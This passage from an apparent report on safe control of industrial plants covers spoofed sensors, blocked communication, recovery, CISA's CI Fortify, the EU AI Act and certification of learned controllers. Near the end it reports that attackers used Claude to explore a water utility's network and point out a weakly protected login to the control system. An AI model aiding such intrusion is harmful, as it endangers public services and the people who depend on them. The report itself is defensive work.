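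A power grid or water network has far more sensors than a drone. With 20 sensors, five of them possibly false, the filter would have to examine 15,504 groups at every step. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by splitting the plant's motion into parts that evolve separately. The filter uses a vote among the sensor readings to rule out some values of each part. It then prepares for the worst remaining value of every part, even if those values could not occur together.

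In a simulation of an unstable four-state plant with five of 11 sensors falsified, this faster filter and two slower ones all kept the plant inside its safe set. The faster one kept the plant further from the edge of that set and changed the commands more. The simulation left out measurement noise. It also gave every state its own actuator, which ensured that a safe command always existed, but few real plants offer that much control.

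Many plants are also nonlinear. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to these plants and adds a margin for what happens between sensor readings. The paper tests the method on a simulated vehicle. As in the linear case, the filter must be able to find a safe command at every step.

*Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses barrier functions to keep voltages and currents within limits in small direct-current grids. It models an attack as a sudden push away from normal operation. This model fits a brief false command well, but not a sensor that keeps giving false readings.

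### A check beside the plant

*A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (Attar and Lucia, 2024) combines several of these ideas for a plant connected to its main controller over a network. The attacker can falsify the readings sent to the controller, the commands sent back, or both, for any length of time. The plant should stay safe throughout and follow its targets as well as the attack permits.

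Two of the four added components are located with the remote controller. A *detector* compares readings with predictions. When it raises an alarm, a *tracking supervisor* stops using the readings and returns to the last one known to be reliable. If the detector can take up to five steps to detect an attack, that reading is six steps old. From that reading, the supervisor calculates every state the plant could be in now and picks one for the controller to treat as the true state.

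The supervisor stops when the plant might leave the region where the controller is known to work, or when continuing would probably take the plant further from its target than the fallback would. It then sends an impossible command to activate the fallback at the plant.

The other two components are beside the plant. A *safety check* uses a local measurement to calculate every state the received command could lead to. If any of them is outside the permitted region, an *emergency controller* takes over. It steers the plant through a series of precomputed regions, each leading into the next, until the plant reaches one where it can stay indefinitely. The remote controller can resume only then, so a corrupted controller cannot regain control halfway. Only the remote side has the current target, so the emergency controller pauses normal production.

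The local check is essential because a covert attacker can evade any detector that monitors only the remote side. The check has to identify commands that could make the next state unsafe, but it does not have to recognise an attack, so a false command that only wastes energy will pass.

Attar and Lucia's method uses recordings of the plant, so the engineer does not need to know its equations. As in robust design, it builds a consistency set, which contains every plant model that could have produced the recordings, and checks the command against every model in the set. Poisoned recordings can void the guarantee because the set may then exclude the real plant.

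Covering so many plants also makes the check cautious. Suppose the data show only that the reactor's factor lies between 1.11 and 1.3. At x = 0.9, a command of −0.2 is safe for the real factor of 1.2, because the next state is at most 0.98. But with a factor of 1.3, the next state could be 1.07, so the check rejects the command and the emergency controller takes over unnecessarily.

Attar and Lucia tested the design on a simulated chemical reactor with two states, concentration and temperature. The data consisted of four recordings of five samples each. The attacker added a growing error to the readings in three separate attacks:

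- In the first, the detector raised the alarm after two steps. The supervisor then ran the reactor without readings for more than 40 steps before handing over to the emergency controller for 22.
- The second attack came in two bursts. The genuine readings between them let the supervisor narrow down the state again, so normal control continued.
- Normal control also continued throughout the third attack, which lasted about 20 steps.

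The new design's average distance from the target was compared with that of two earlier designs. One, by Gheitasi and Lucia, uses an exact model. The other, from *A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), has no supervisor and activates the emergency controller whenever it detects an attack.

| Design | Average tracking error |
|---|---|
| Normal operation without attacks | 1.22 |
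| Supervisor with an exact model | 1.24 |
| Supervisor with recorded data | 1.57 |
| Emergency controller at every detected attack | 6.66 |

The supervisor is clearly useful in this test, since the defence itself causes most of the damage in the last row. Excessive caution caused only one unnecessary switch in about 109 decisions. The sets of possible next states averaged about 1,760 times the area an exact model would give, but were still tiny compared with the permitted region.

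The simulated plant, however, is stable without control and had very small disturbances, so the supervisor could predict its state for a long time. It could not do so for the small reactor in the running example. Six steps after the last trusted reading, the reactor's state could be anywhere within 0.99 of the predicted value, and one step later the range would be wider than the safe set. If the detector took up to five steps to detect an attack, the supervisor would have to hand over control immediately.

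In the simulation, the tracking error stayed close to 1.58 whether the assumed worst-case detection delay was zero, five or seven steps. In theory, safety does not depend on detection speed, because the check beside the plant does not wait for the detector. But all three simulated attacks altered only the readings sent to the remote controller. The simulation did not test malicious commands, so only the proof supports the claim of safety against them.

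### When the fallback shares the compromised sensor

The proof assumes that the safety check and the emergency controller receive genuine local readings. If the attacker alters the sensor or the device that reads it, the check and the controller will both act on the false value. As in the biased thermometer example, false readings can drive the reactor out of its safe set even under u = −0.9x, so switching from a learned controller to this verified rule does not help if the rule uses the same thermometer.

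A fallback controller needs at least one sensor of its own, preferably one that measures a different quantity and has no connection to the main network. The safety filter should be the last device before the actuator, because it cannot catch changes made to a command after the check. If the filter runs on the same PLC as the main controller, one stolen password may be enough to alter both.

If operators can stop a process safely, the fallback can be a shutdown, which requires only a reliable signal and not an accurate estimate of the state. A power grid has no such option, because switching it off is the harm the operator is trying to prevent. Mechanical protection needs no software, so a spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant.

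## Control when communication is cut or a site is isolated

Blocking messages takes less knowledge of a plant than falsifying them, and for an unstable plant it can be just as dangerous. Suppose the small reactor's actuator applies a command of zero whenever no message arrives. A lost step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2, while a received one multiplies it by 0.3. If the attacker blocks a share p of the steps and there are no disturbances, the deviation shrinks in the long run when

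1.2^p × 0.3^(1−p) < 1

This holds for p below about 87%. For example, six lost steps and one received step together multiply the deviation by 0.9.

### Limits on frequency and duration

Engineers often treat ordinary message loss as random, but an attacker can choose the worst moment to block messages. In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, De Persis and Tesi (2013) therefore limited only the total duration of a denial-of-service attack and assumed nothing about its pattern. Their later work also limits how often outages begin. In any period of length t, the attacker may start at most η + t/τ outages, and the total outage time may be at most κ + t/T.

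Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service: Robust Design*, studied a controller that sits beside the actuator and receives measurements over the network. During an outage it predicts the missing measurements from a model. If the sensor tries to send a measurement every Δ seconds, this controller can keep a linear plant stable under every attack within the limits, provided that

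1/T + Δ/τ < 1

The first term is the long-run share of time the network is down. The second is needed because even a very short outage can block a whole message, so an attacker who timed brief outages to hit every transmission would block all communication even though the network was working almost all the time. Once the sum reaches 1, the limits allow attacks that block every message, and no controller that depends on those messages can stabilise an unstable plant. The 87% figure for the reactor counts lost steps directly, so it needs no separate term for frequency.

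### Why a stable loop can still be unsafe

Stability describes the long run, but a plant can leave its safe set during a single outage. Four lost steps in a row raise the reactor's deviation from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and then 1.04, even without disturbances. This can happen when the long-run loss rate is far below 87%.

The constants η and κ do not appear in the stability condition, so the theorem holds however large they are. But κ matters for safety because it limits the length of a single outage to κ/(1 − 1/T). Suppose the attacker can block at most κ + n/2 of any n steps, which is half of them in the long run. If κ is 1, the attacker can block at most two steps in a row, and a reactor that starts on target stays within 0.64 of it, even with disturbances. If κ is 10, the attacker can block 20 steps in a row, and the reactor can leave its safe set on the fifth blocked step.

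Disturbances also lower the loss rate the reactor can tolerate. If the attacker repeatedly blocks three steps and lets one through, the loss rate is 75%, which is low enough for stability. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, however, a reactor that starts on target leaves the safe set at the fifteenth step.

A safety guarantee therefore needs a limit on how long an outage can last, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it. In the Polish attack, the intruders disabled the communication units, so the outage lasted until someone repaired the units. Engineers can instead calculate how long the plant stays safe without messages and make sure that something else takes over before that time runs out.

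### Keeping control during an outage

De Persis and Tesi assume that the actuator repeats its last command when messages stop. In the reactor, this can be worse than applying zero. At a deviation of 0.5, the last command is −0.45, which brings the reactor to 0.15. If the actuator keeps repeating that command, the reactor overshoots to −0.27, −0.77 and then −1.38, leaving the safe set at the third lost step. With a command of zero, the deviation would grow only from 0.15 to 0.26 over the same three steps. Zero could be the worse choice in a plant that needs a steady command to balance demand, such as a pump that feeds a town.

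**Buffered commands.** The controller can send a series of planned commands with each message, and the actuator carries them out in order if no new message arrives. Feng and Tesi (2017), in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service*, simulated this on an unstable plant with two states, under a 50-second attack that blocked about 70% of transmissions. Without a buffer the plant was unstable, but with five buffered commands it behaved satisfactorily. The theoretical guarantee requires at least 50, because it covers the worst attack within the limits. Five commands lasted half a second and the average outage almost 0.9 seconds, so the result is better than the buffer's size suggests. But the disturbances were small, at most 0.01.

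A stored plan helps less when disturbances are larger, because it cannot respond to them. Suppose the reactor's controller reads 0.5 and sends a long plan, and a steady disturbance of 0.1 follows. The reactor then leaves its safe set at the sixth lost message instead of the fourth. Storing more commands would not help, because the later ones are nearly zero.

**Local control.** A controller beside the actuator can use any measurement that gets through and compute new commands while it waits for the next one. In the same simulation, the sum in the stability condition was 0.77, low enough for the local controller to meet the condition without a buffer. Feng and Tesi point out that this arrangement needs a wired or dedicated link to the actuator, which may be too expensive or inflexible. If the sensor is also wired directly to the controller, blocking the network cannot interrupt the basic control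 loop.

**Event-triggered sending.** Instead of sending at fixed times, the sensor can send only when the state has changed enough to matter. In De Persis and Tesi's version, it sends when the difference between the current state and the last one delivered reaches a fraction σ of the current state. If no acknowledgement comes back, the sensor keeps trying, so that a fresh measurement gets through as soon as the outage ends. They prove that deviations die out if the share of time under attack is below

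(λ − σc) / (λ + ρ)

Here λ is the rate at which deviations shrink with fresh measurements, ρ is a cautious bound on how fast they grow during an outage, and c depends on how strongly the commands act on the plant. With the reactor's per-step rates (λ = 1.2 and ρ = 0.18) and σ = 0, the formula gives the same 87%. A larger σ reduces the number of messages but lowers the limit. If σc is half of λ, the limit falls to about 43%.

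Sending fewer messages also makes silence ambiguous. When no message arrives, the controller may be unable to distinguish a quiet plant from a sensor blocked by an attacker. A short message at regular intervals would resolve this, but it would add back some of the traffic saved.

*Data-Driven Co-Design of Event-Triggered and Sparse Control for Resource-Aware Networked Control Systems* (2026) designs event-triggered control from recorded data. Given thresholds for sending sensor readings and commands, the method looks for a gain matrix that stabilises every plant consistent with those data and has as few nonzero entries as possible. The paper aims to save communication, not to resist attacks, and this stability result does not account for disturbances.

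Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Resilient Predictive Control under Denial-of-Service*, adapted a data-driven method related to DeePC to handle lost measurements. Whenever a measurement arrives, the controller uses recorded data to plan its inputs several steps ahead. During an outage it carries out the plan, and it sends zero input if the outage outlasts the plan. Liu and colleagues prove that the controller tolerates the same frequency and duration of attacks as the best design with a known model, provided that the noise is small and the plant starts near its target.

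Liu and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated unstable batch reactor with four states, using 100 recorded samples. In one test, the discrete-time counterpart of the sum in Feng and Tesi's condition was 0.88. The controller performed better than two model-based controllers, but these relied on a model fitted to the same noisy recording, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was partly fitted to the noise. The comparison therefore does not show that the method would beat a controller with an accurate model.

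The proof assumes the attacker blocks only measurements. If the attacker may also block commands, Liu and colleagues suggest adding a buffer at the plant. An attacker can also delay messages without blocking them, and data-driven theory covers delay less well. Wang and colleagues found only two data-driven studies of delay, and both assume the delay is constant and known while engineers record the data.

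### When many controllers must agree

Controllers in a grid or microgrid may settle on a common value by exchanging messages. For example, inverters in a microgrid cut off from the main grid may need to agree on the fraction of rated power each should deliver. If each inverter repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' values, a single false participant that always reports 0.95 will eventually pull all the others to 0.95.

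The inverters can prevent this by discarding extreme values. If each has at most F false neighbours, it drops the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below it, or all the values on either side that has fewer than F. It then averages the rest with its own value. Suppose five inverters all communicate with each other. Four genuine ones start at 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.60, and the false one reports 0.95. With F = 1, the genuine inverters move to values between 0.54 and 0.553 in one round. Simple averaging would take them all to 0.62, which is higher than any genuine starting value.

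The rule needs a well-connected network. In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues showed that a network is sufficiently connected if, for any two non-overlapping groups of participants, at least one group has a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. The five inverters meet this condition for F = 1.

Inverters with many neighbours can still fail to agree. For example, ten inverters could be split evenly between two sites, each connected to the four others at its own site and to one at the other site. If one site starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.6, every inverter discards the only value that differs from its own, so the sites never agree, even without an attack. Blocking messages has the same effect as removing links, so an attacker who cannot falsify anything may still prevent agreement.

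The rule may also make an inverter discard a genuine warning from the only participant that can detect a problem, even when no participant is sending false data. The final value lies within the range of the genuine starting values but need not be their average, and agreement on a number does not make the physical grid stable. *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) addresses stability directly, deriving the frequency and duration of communication outages that a network of physically linked subsystems can withstand.

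### Recovery

Keeping a plant safe during an attack does not restore normal service. In *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks*, Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025) seek a way to restore it while the attacker is still present. In their model, events such as a machine starting or a tank becoming full move the plant between a finite number of states. A supervisor disables events that could lead to danger, but the attacker can re-enable some of them.

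Once the supervisor detects this, it steers the plant to a region where none of the events the attacker can enable can occur. If the attacker can start a pump, for example, the region could contain only states in which the pump's breaker is open. The route must avoid unsafe states and any state where the attacker could act again. If an event the supervisor can't control, such as a tank filling up, diverts the plant, there must be another route that meets the same conditions.

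Some earlier methods stop everything they can when they detect an attack, which is safe but ends production. Others assume that operators can shut the attacker out immediately or have a fallback controller that the attacker cannot reach, like the emergency controllers described earlier. Oliveira and colleagues assume neither, but they do assume that the supervisor detects every such attack as it happens and that an engineer has already specified the region. The more events an attacker can enable, the smaller that region is likely to be. The small reactor has no such region, because a false command of +1 has an effect in every state, so its operators would first have to disconnect the actuator from the network.

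Operators must then restore trusted software, as staff at the smaller Polish heating plant did from backups. A learned controller makes it harder to know which backup to trust. If an attacker poisoned the training data, every saved copy of the resulting policy contains the same fault, and each may carry a valid signature. Operators therefore need to keep the training records and design software as well as the finished policy, so they can rebuild the policy.

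Retraining should start from the protected recording made at commissioning, if there is one. Records made during the attack are suspect, and those made under the fallback controller may vary too little to be useful. The plant may also have changed since commissioning, so a short new experiment can help check the old recording. Suppose the old recording gives the reactor's factor as 1.2 and the new one gives 1.5. The operator cannot tell from these numbers alone whether equipment has worn or someone has tampered with a sensor. In the meantime, the controller u = −0.9x can run the reactor because it is safe for both factors, as long as the live readings are genuine.

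All this can take a long time. The training organisation SANS Institute (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial cybersecurity professionals for its *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*. It found that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48 hours, but took more than a month to remedy almost one in five. These figures cover all kinds of industrial incidents. Recovering a learned controller could take longer if its owners also had to find clean data.

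### Isolation for weeks or months

Operators may also cut communication themselves to keep an attacker out. In CI Fortify, guidance released on 5 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks critical infrastructure operators to prepare for this. According to JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense, writing in the trade magazine POWER, CISA assumes that in a conflict, attackers would already have some access to operational technology, and operators could lose their telecommunications, internet, vendors and service providers.

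CI Fortify has two objectives, isolation and recovery. For isolation, operators should be able to disconnect their operational technology from business and outside networks and continue essential services "for weeks to months". They need to identify priority customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and decide how much service each must receive. For recovery, they should document their systems, back up important files, and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. CISA warns that restoring a system may require a licensing server or a connection to the business network. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to ask vendors which communications their products depend on.

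The Australian Cyber Security Centre had published guidance under the same name about seven months earlier. *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to identify which systems are vital to each critical service and where they could disconnect them. It notes that not all operational technology is vital. A plant may be able to do without a learned controller that only saves energy.

What isolation does to a controller with a remote model depends on the model's role:

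| Role of the remote model | What happens when the link goes | What the plant needs on site |
|---|---|---|
| Sends every command | Control stops once any buffer runs out | A complete local controller |
| Sends gains or targets | The local loop continues with old values | Default values tested for all expected conditions |
| Supplies forecasts or detects attacks | The loop continues, but with less information | Simpler forecasts and local alarms |
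| Trains a policy that runs on site | The policy continues without updates | The policy, its licence and the means to restore both |

Buffered commands cannot cover four weeks of isolation. At one command a minute, 50 stored commands last less than an hour, and four weeks would take more than 40,000. Every message from the remote model is lost during isolation, so the limits on frequency and duration no longer offer any guarantee. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* lists cloud platforms among the services operators should be ready to do without. An unstable plant whose controller runs in the cloud therefore needs a second controller on site.

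Even a local policy may become less suitable as seasons change and equipment wears. A simple robust controller can have an advantage here, as with the reactor's u = −0.9x, which tolerates a wide range of factors without new data or outside help. Isolation also does not repair a poisoned policy or remove an intruder's program from a PLC. If attackers are already inside, as CI Fortify assumes, operators still need to check their local controllers after disconnecting.

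Manual operation is the last resort, but few organisations seem able to sustain it for long. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, citing a SANS survey in a November 2026 report, says that only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The blog does not give the survey's year or the exact question. The figure may come from the SANS Institute's *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), a presentation scheduled for a week before the coalition published its report.

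Having a plan is more common. In an earlier SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. Together, the two figures suggest that many plans would not last through the weeks or months that CI Fortify describes. They do not show a decline, because they come from different questions.

Learned control could widen this gap if staff lose practice. Without the policy, staff at ENEOS would have to make almost 200 rounds of manual valve adjustments in 48 hours. A plant that has relied on such a policy for years would still need enough people who know how to do this work.

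Some plants may also be unable to disconnect safely. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that isolating some old systems would cause serious operational problems. Castellanos writes that most utilities are less isolated than they assume. Disconnecting the outside links in a supervised test, while the plant runs under safe conditions, would reveal both problems before an emergency.

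## What the results can tell policymakers

Some AI systems can already change what industrial plants do. In a SANS Institute survey described in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. These figures don't show how common learned controllers are, because write access can mean anything from occasionally setting a new target to directly controlling a valve. The unsure responses do indicate that many owners don't know what their AI can reach. The AI platform, cloud host and automation vendor are typically separate parties, and none of them documents whether the combined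 system can send commands.

### Advice from the security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most specific official text on AI in operational technology. According to its closing disclaimer, everything in it is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote it with seven other bodies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2025) announced it on 3 December 2025.

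The agencies tell operators to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. Operators who still choose AI should keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and set the performance and safety thresholds that trigger the return. The agencies also advise limiting how far AI actively controls a plant without a human in the loop. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Operators should ask vendors whether a product can run on site without constant internet access, and should be able to switch off its AI features themselves.

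Most of this guidance agrees with the control theory, but two points should be stricter. The first is the thresholds, which work only if the sensor readings are accurate. The reactor's biased thermometer read close to target while the reactor was outside its safe set, so a threshold on that reading would never have triggered the switch. The agencies suggest using alternative sensors to validate AI output, but in their section on fail-safe mechanisms they do not call for a fallback with its own sensors.

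The agencies recommend continuously refining models with new plant data. This helps when equipment wears, but it also gives attackers a permanent route into the training data. Unprotected records cannot improve a worst-case guarantee, so operators should retrain safety-related models on protected records and test each new version before putting it into service.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, it must also include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

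These duties cover much of what this report has described, but the Act doesn't specify how much robustness is appropriate. A provider, the company that supplies the system, could argue that the system should tolerate one false sensor or five. Article 13 requires the provider to state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity in the instructions for use, and those instructions could include a declared attack bound.

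European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the current start dates for the duties as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready. A system in service before its date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities are treated separately. A private operator could therefore run a control policy installed in 2026 for many years without meeting Article 15. Whether retraining counts as a significant change could become an important question for learned controllers.

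The Act may also leave out many learned controllers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not listed, so a policy like the one at ENEOS would have to qualify through the rules on products.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Recital 7, part of the explanatory text before the articles, defines a safety function by the provider's stated purpose. A system has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

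Classifying a system by its stated purpose is reasonable for a program that schedules maintenance, but it leaves a gap for controllers, because an attacker can use anything the system can do. A control policy meant to save steam by moving two valves can also move them dangerously. Operators cannot assume from the recital alone that such a policy is exempt, because the definition adopted in 2024 also covered components whose failure endangers people or property. Lawmakers could close the gap by considering which equipment a system can send commands to, as well as its purpose.

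The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains how to classify systems under the EU's AI Act. It states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Act's infrastructure category as narrow, with several conditions that a system must meet together.

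An operator whose controller falls outside the AI Act still has security duties. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy and water to manage cyber risks, whatever software they run. Their measures must cover backups and supply chain security.

### Standards and US rules

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this standard, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17. It can help a provider show that its organisation has proper procedures, but it does little to show how many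 sensors can give false readings before the provider's controller fails.

CISA and its partners note a similar gap in standards beyond the EU. Current international AI standards are mostly written for IT, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. The agencies point to three AI security documents from ETSI, a European standards body, including one on data supply chain security.

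The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary advice, including its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which the joint guidance recommends, and its guide to operational technology (OT) security. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding rules. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover access, configuration changes and recovery plans, and a US utility that violates them can be fined more than a million dollars a day. They apply to the bulk power system, meaning large generators and high-voltage transmission, but not to most local distribution. A learned controller on a covered system has to meet the same rules as other software there, but good access control does not prove that the controller's commands are safe.

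Functional-safety standards cover equipment whose failure could hurt someone. Regulators, insurers and customers often require the main one, IEC 61508, although it is not a law. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, and its 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at the upper three. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI inside and alongside safety functions but sets no requirements. For now, a conventional safety function around a learned controller is much easier to certify than the controller itself.

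### From results to requirements

Each mathematical result described so far holds only under stated assumptions. A regulator can ask the operator to put those assumptions in writing and test them:

| Result | Assumption | Possible requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data cannot certify a hard limit on an output if an attacker can change its records | The protected records are beyond the attacker's reach | Protected storage for every output with a hard safety limit | An outside team tries to change a record, using the access that staff, contractors and vendors have |
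| One controller can be safe for every plant within a bound | Attack and model error together stay within the bound | A declared attack bound giving channels, size and duration, with evidence for each | Simulate attacks up to the bound, then beyond it until the plant leaves its safe set |
| An estimator can outvote false sensors | One intrusion cannot reach more sensors than the method tolerates | Independent sensors, with no shared gateway, password or remote-access account | On a test bench, falsify all sensors that share any of these |
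| A verified fallback can keep the plant safe when the learned controller fails | It receives genuine readings and takes over in time | A fallback that does not share the learned controller's sensors | Falsify the learned controller's readings and time the switch |
| A plant stays safe for a known time without messages | Disturbances stay within their bound | A tested time without communication, longer than the backup needs to take over | Disconnect the link under supervision |
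| A separate program can reject settings that are stable but unsafe | The sender of the settings cannot alter the program | An acceptance test for every new gain, target or model | Submit a stable but unsafe setting, such as a gain of 0.25 in the reactor |

The declared bound for the reactor could be a short statement that an attacker can falsify one of three thermometers by any amount and block commands for up to four steps, but cannot alter the stored temperature records. An engineer can check each of these claims. The operator should give the declaration to the regulator but not publish it, because an attacker could learn from it what would exceed the bound.

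Each figure depends on the conditions assumed in calculating it. The reactor is safe for four steps without commands if it starts within 0.14 of its target. If operators may run it up to 0.5 from the target, it is safe for only two steps. The declared time should therefore apply to the worst state in which the plant is allowed to operate.

An operator who tests one assumption at a time, perhaps with a different contractor for each, can also miss a failure that occurs only when two assumptions are wrong together. Suppose the reactor's factor may be as high as 1.25 instead of 1.2. After normal control and then four steps without commands, the deviation is at most 0.95, so the reactor passes. It also passes with a factor of 1.2 and thermometer errors of up to 0.05, when the deviation is at most 0.97. With both the higher factor and the thermometer errors, the deviation can reach 1.12 and the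 reactor fails.

A supervised disconnection test shows only what happened under that day's conditions. The calculation covers the worst conditions but may rest on a wrong model. Operators need both, and a test result outside the calculated range would show that the model is wrong.

Simple rules based on equipment limits also need a safety margin. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends rejecting AI-generated targets outside equipment limits, capping how fast targets can change, flagging unusual values and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes. These measures are sensible and cheap. But a target within the equipment's limits can still be unsafe, as the reactor's target of 0.9 was, because the highest safe target for the reactor is about 0.86.

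Few organisations seem to test such claims today. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) describes another SANS survey, in which every security chief expected the plant to keep running if the company's IT were fully compromised. Among the 696 practitioners surveyed, 40% did not know whether their critical processes could run manually for more than 48 hours. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical validation. SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller than the main one, but the disagreement is a good reason to require a test instead of a signed statement. The test should include the operators who would run the plant by hand. Leaders said that only 58% of their exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to attend.

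### What a guarantee can prove in certification

A mathematical guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, the plant stays in its safe set". It is strong evidence that safety follows from the assumptions, because it covers every case within the bound, including ones nobody thought to test. Some guarantees are also easy to check. When design software finds a gain and a Lyapunov function, the certifier can put both into the inequality and confirm that it holds, without trusting the software.

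The certifier must then establish four things that the theorem leaves open:

- **The assumptions are true.** This needs site inspections, penetration tests and engineering evidence. Some assumptions are out of reach even then. No analysis of stored records alone can certify that they are clean.
- **The theorem applies to this controller.** Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues proved a result for smooth policies and then trained one that was not smooth, and the attacks that Liu and colleagues simulated were much larger than their assumed bound.
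- **The installed system matches the mathematics.** In the Simplex example, a delay of one step in the switch made the original threshold unsafe.
- **The proven property is the one people need.** A certificate of stability does not say that a pressure stays below its limit.

A worst-case guarantee also gives no probability of failure, which functional-safety standards usually require. At the third level of IEC 61508, a safety function that rarely has to act must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, if the tests resemble the real demands. Such testing works for random faults, but an attacker can look for a demand that the tests left out. A certificate should therefore report the failure rate for random faults separately from the bound for attacks.

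The proof is valid only for the plant and controller it covers. A new pump can alter the plant, and a software update can alter the controller, so the certificate should name the versions and operating range it covers. Recertifying a control policy that is retrained every month would be a heavy burden. Certifying the safety filter and fallback instead reduces this work, because the owner can change the policy freely as long as the filter, the fallback and the plant stay the same.

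### Human approval and fast attacks

According to the joint guidance, human approval lets operators add context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. The long review at ENEOS gave staff time to find mistakes before the policy took control. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt a high-risk system.

The objection to requiring approval is that some attacks leave no time for it. If the reactor ran at one step a second, a command stuck at +1 would take it out of its safe set in two seconds. At that rate, approving every command would also mean 86,400 decisions a day, too many for anyone to consider carefully. CISA and its partners acknowledge part of the problem when they warn that active AI control can go wrong faster than operators notice.

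An operator whose screen shows false readings, as described in the 2026 US advisory, may approve a harmful command in good faith. Attackers may also deceive the operator directly. One in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff, and plants often approve field changes by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice.

Decisions seem best divided between people and automatic checks by how quickly they must be made. A person should approve new models, gains and targets, as well as the return to learned control after the fallback has taken over, because these decisions can wait. A verified automatic check should handle individual commands in a fast loop. If an operator counts human approval as a safeguard, the regulator can ask it to compare the time people took to notice, decide and act in an exercise with the time the plant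 takes to leave its safe set.

### Basic security and advanced control

Recent attacks support spending on basic security first. A robust controller would not have fixed the weak logins that let intruders into the Polish sites. Hoffman writes that the entry points in the 2026 survey were largely the same as a year earlier, but that attacks are now faster, more numerous and harder to notice. Devices reachable from the internet were an initial way into the systems of 44% of respondents, up from 33%.

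AI makes these weaknesses easier to find. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that operators should be able to monitor their plants before adding AI to them. Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells such monitoring. At a press briefing in Japan, he described attackers who entered a Mexican water utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. According to a Japanese report carried by Head Topics, the model found a device connected to the water control system and a login screen that needed only a password, and identified them as a possible way in.

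One reason to use advanced control is that basic measures fail. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% named compromised USB drives, laptops and other removable media as a way in, and these can carry an attack into a plant with no network connection. Supply-chain compromise rose from 21% to 30%. Passwords don't stop a contractor from delivering poisoned data through a legitimate account. John Strand, who has doubts about isolating old systems, told The IT Nerd that operators often cannot easily replace them either. These operators need protection that works while insecure devices remain in place.

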